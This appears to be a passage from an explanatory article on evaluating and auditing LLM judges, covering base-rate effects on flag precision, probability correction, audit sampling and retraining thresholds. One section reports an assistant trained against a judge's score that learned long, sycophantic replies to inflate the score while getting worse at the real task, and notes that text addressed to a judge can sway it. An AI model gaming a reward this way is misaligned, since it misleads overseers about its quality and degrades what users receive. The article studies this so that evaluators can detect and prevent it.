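Another approach is to train a separate model to predict which judges are reliable on a given text. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) did this and tested the predictions on sources held out of the training data. For judging the relevance of retrieved information, the method beat every individual judge and every fixed panel on all three held-out sources. For judging summaries, it worked well on three sources and less well on a fourth. So a reliability predictor, like a judge, can do worse on unfamiliar data.

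### When bad dialogues become rare

A change in the proportions of good and bad conversations can make a judge useless, even if its accuracy on each kind stays the same. This could happen to a judge that catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones.

| Bad dialogues in 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,250 | 375 | 86% |
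| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers and students, ran into this problem as its monitoring matured. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that only 0.6% of the flags from MagicSchool's judges were correct. The team chose a judge model separately for each question, softened the rubrics, and flagged a case only if it failed every one of several repeated runs. This cut confirmed false flags by 99% and raised the share of correct flags to 49%. The revised judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of extreme failures. That set doesn't measure how many milder failures they now miss, and requiring a case to fail every run is bound to miss some.

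A fine-tuned judge has an additional problem because it learns how common each label was in training. If it outputs probabilities, a developer can correct them. With *π* as the share of bad dialogues in training and *π′* as the share now,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose half of the training dialogues were bad, but only 1% of new dialogues are. If the judge gives a new dialogue a 90% probability of being bad, the odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying by 1/99 to account for the lower rate gives odds of 0.09, or a probability of 8%. This correction assumes that bad dialogues are rarer but otherwise the same as before. If the developer has fixed the obvious faults and only the subtle ones remain, the correction will be wrong.

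### Assistants trained against the judge

Using the judge's score as a training reward is probably the hardest test, because training changes the assistant in whatever way raises the score. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, a small model learned to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. It wrote 16 candidate replies for each conversation, and a prompted judge gave each reply a total score of up to 2, based on how closely it matched the real reply in meaning and how much of the real reply's information it contained.

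Over 1,000 training steps, the score rose to about 1.4, or 1.8 if the model reasoned before replying, but the model became worse at the actual task. The average log-probability it gave to real human replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and to −10.2 with it. Human raters had preferred the model's reply to the real one 36.5% of the time before this training, but never did afterwards. The replies had become long and sycophantic, full of affirmations and side details that the judge scored highly. The same model trained directly on real replies had a win rate of 47.25%.

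That judge was a prompted model with only 3 billion parameters, and it scored one reply at a time. A stronger or fine-tuned judge would probably be harder to exploit, but fine-tuning doesn't remove the danger. The judge's training labels cover conversations from earlier assistants, and training rewards the new assistant for producing different ones. Subramanian also found that text addressed to the judge can sway some models.

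Agreement with people isn't a full test of a judge whose ratings will be used to train a model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that finer rating scales often improved the models trained on a judge's ratings without consistently making the judge more accurate. Using a judge to pick the best of several finished replies consistently improved the results. This use is less risky because the model writing the replies doesn't learn from the scores. A team that does train on the scores needs people, or at least a judge not used in training, to check the new assistant's conversations regularly.

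### An audit and a rule for retraining

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing judges, which Lagonsin (2026) summarises in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. The guidance recommends running the judge repeatedly on the same text to see whether its scores are stable, measuring its agreement with experts using a chance-corrected statistic such as kappa, and comparing at least two different models. Measuring agreement with experts matters most, because a judge can give the same wrong score every time.

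The audit needs fresh conversations with human labels. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, part of Google's documentation for web developers, suggests 30 to 50 labelled examples. That is enough to identify a broken judge but too few to detect one that is getting worse. If a judge agrees with people on 34 of 40 examples, its true agreement could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. To save time, Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* suggests having a model write the first labels for experts to correct. In an audit, this risks drawing the experts towards the judge's own verdicts, so they should label the conversations without seeing those verdicts. The same page sensibly advises having a second expert check a subset and fixing the rubric if the two disagree.

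When bad dialogues are rare, a random sample contains few of them, so it makes sense to sample flagged and unflagged dialogues separately. Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 dialogues. Reviewers check 100 of the flagged ones and find 30 bad, which implies about 150 bad dialogues among the 500. They check 200 of the other 9,500 and find 1 bad, which implies that the judge missed about 48. The judge would then catch about 76% of the bad dialogues. But if the reviewers had found two bad dialogues among the 200 instead of one, the estimate would be 61%. Planted faults can supplement the sample with little effort, especially faults that depend on something the user wrote many turns earlier.

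The results should show agreement separately by length, domain and assistant. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that judges checking long agent outputs were less reliable for coding than for other work, which an overall average would hide. A breakdown by assistant would reveal a bias like the one the DSTC12 judges showed towards Mistral's model. Before using the judge in a new domain, the developer can leave one existing domain out of the training data and test the judge on it.

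If the judge compares pairs, the audit should also test each pair in both orders and count how many verdicts change. On JudgeBench, swapping the order changed 8–13% of verdicts for Subramanian's strongest decision models and 39% for Kev-4B.

Between audits, a rise in disagreement with a second judge often means that something has changed. Continued agreement is less informative when the two judges make the same errors. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

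The rule for retraining has to allow for chance. If a judge agreed with people on 80% of 200 dialogues at launch, its agreement on another 200 would have to fall by about 8 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 800 dialogues each time, 4 points would be enough. Even a significant drop may only mean that the new conversations are harder for anyone to judge, so the developer should also check how well people agree with each other on them and how well a strong prompted judge does. If all three have fallen, retraining may not help. If only the fine-tuned judge has fallen, the developer should train it further on newly labelled dialogues, then test it on both the old and the new conversations. The developer should also rescore earlier assistants with the retrained judge, because otherwise a newer assistant may seem better only because the retrained judge gives higher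 scores.
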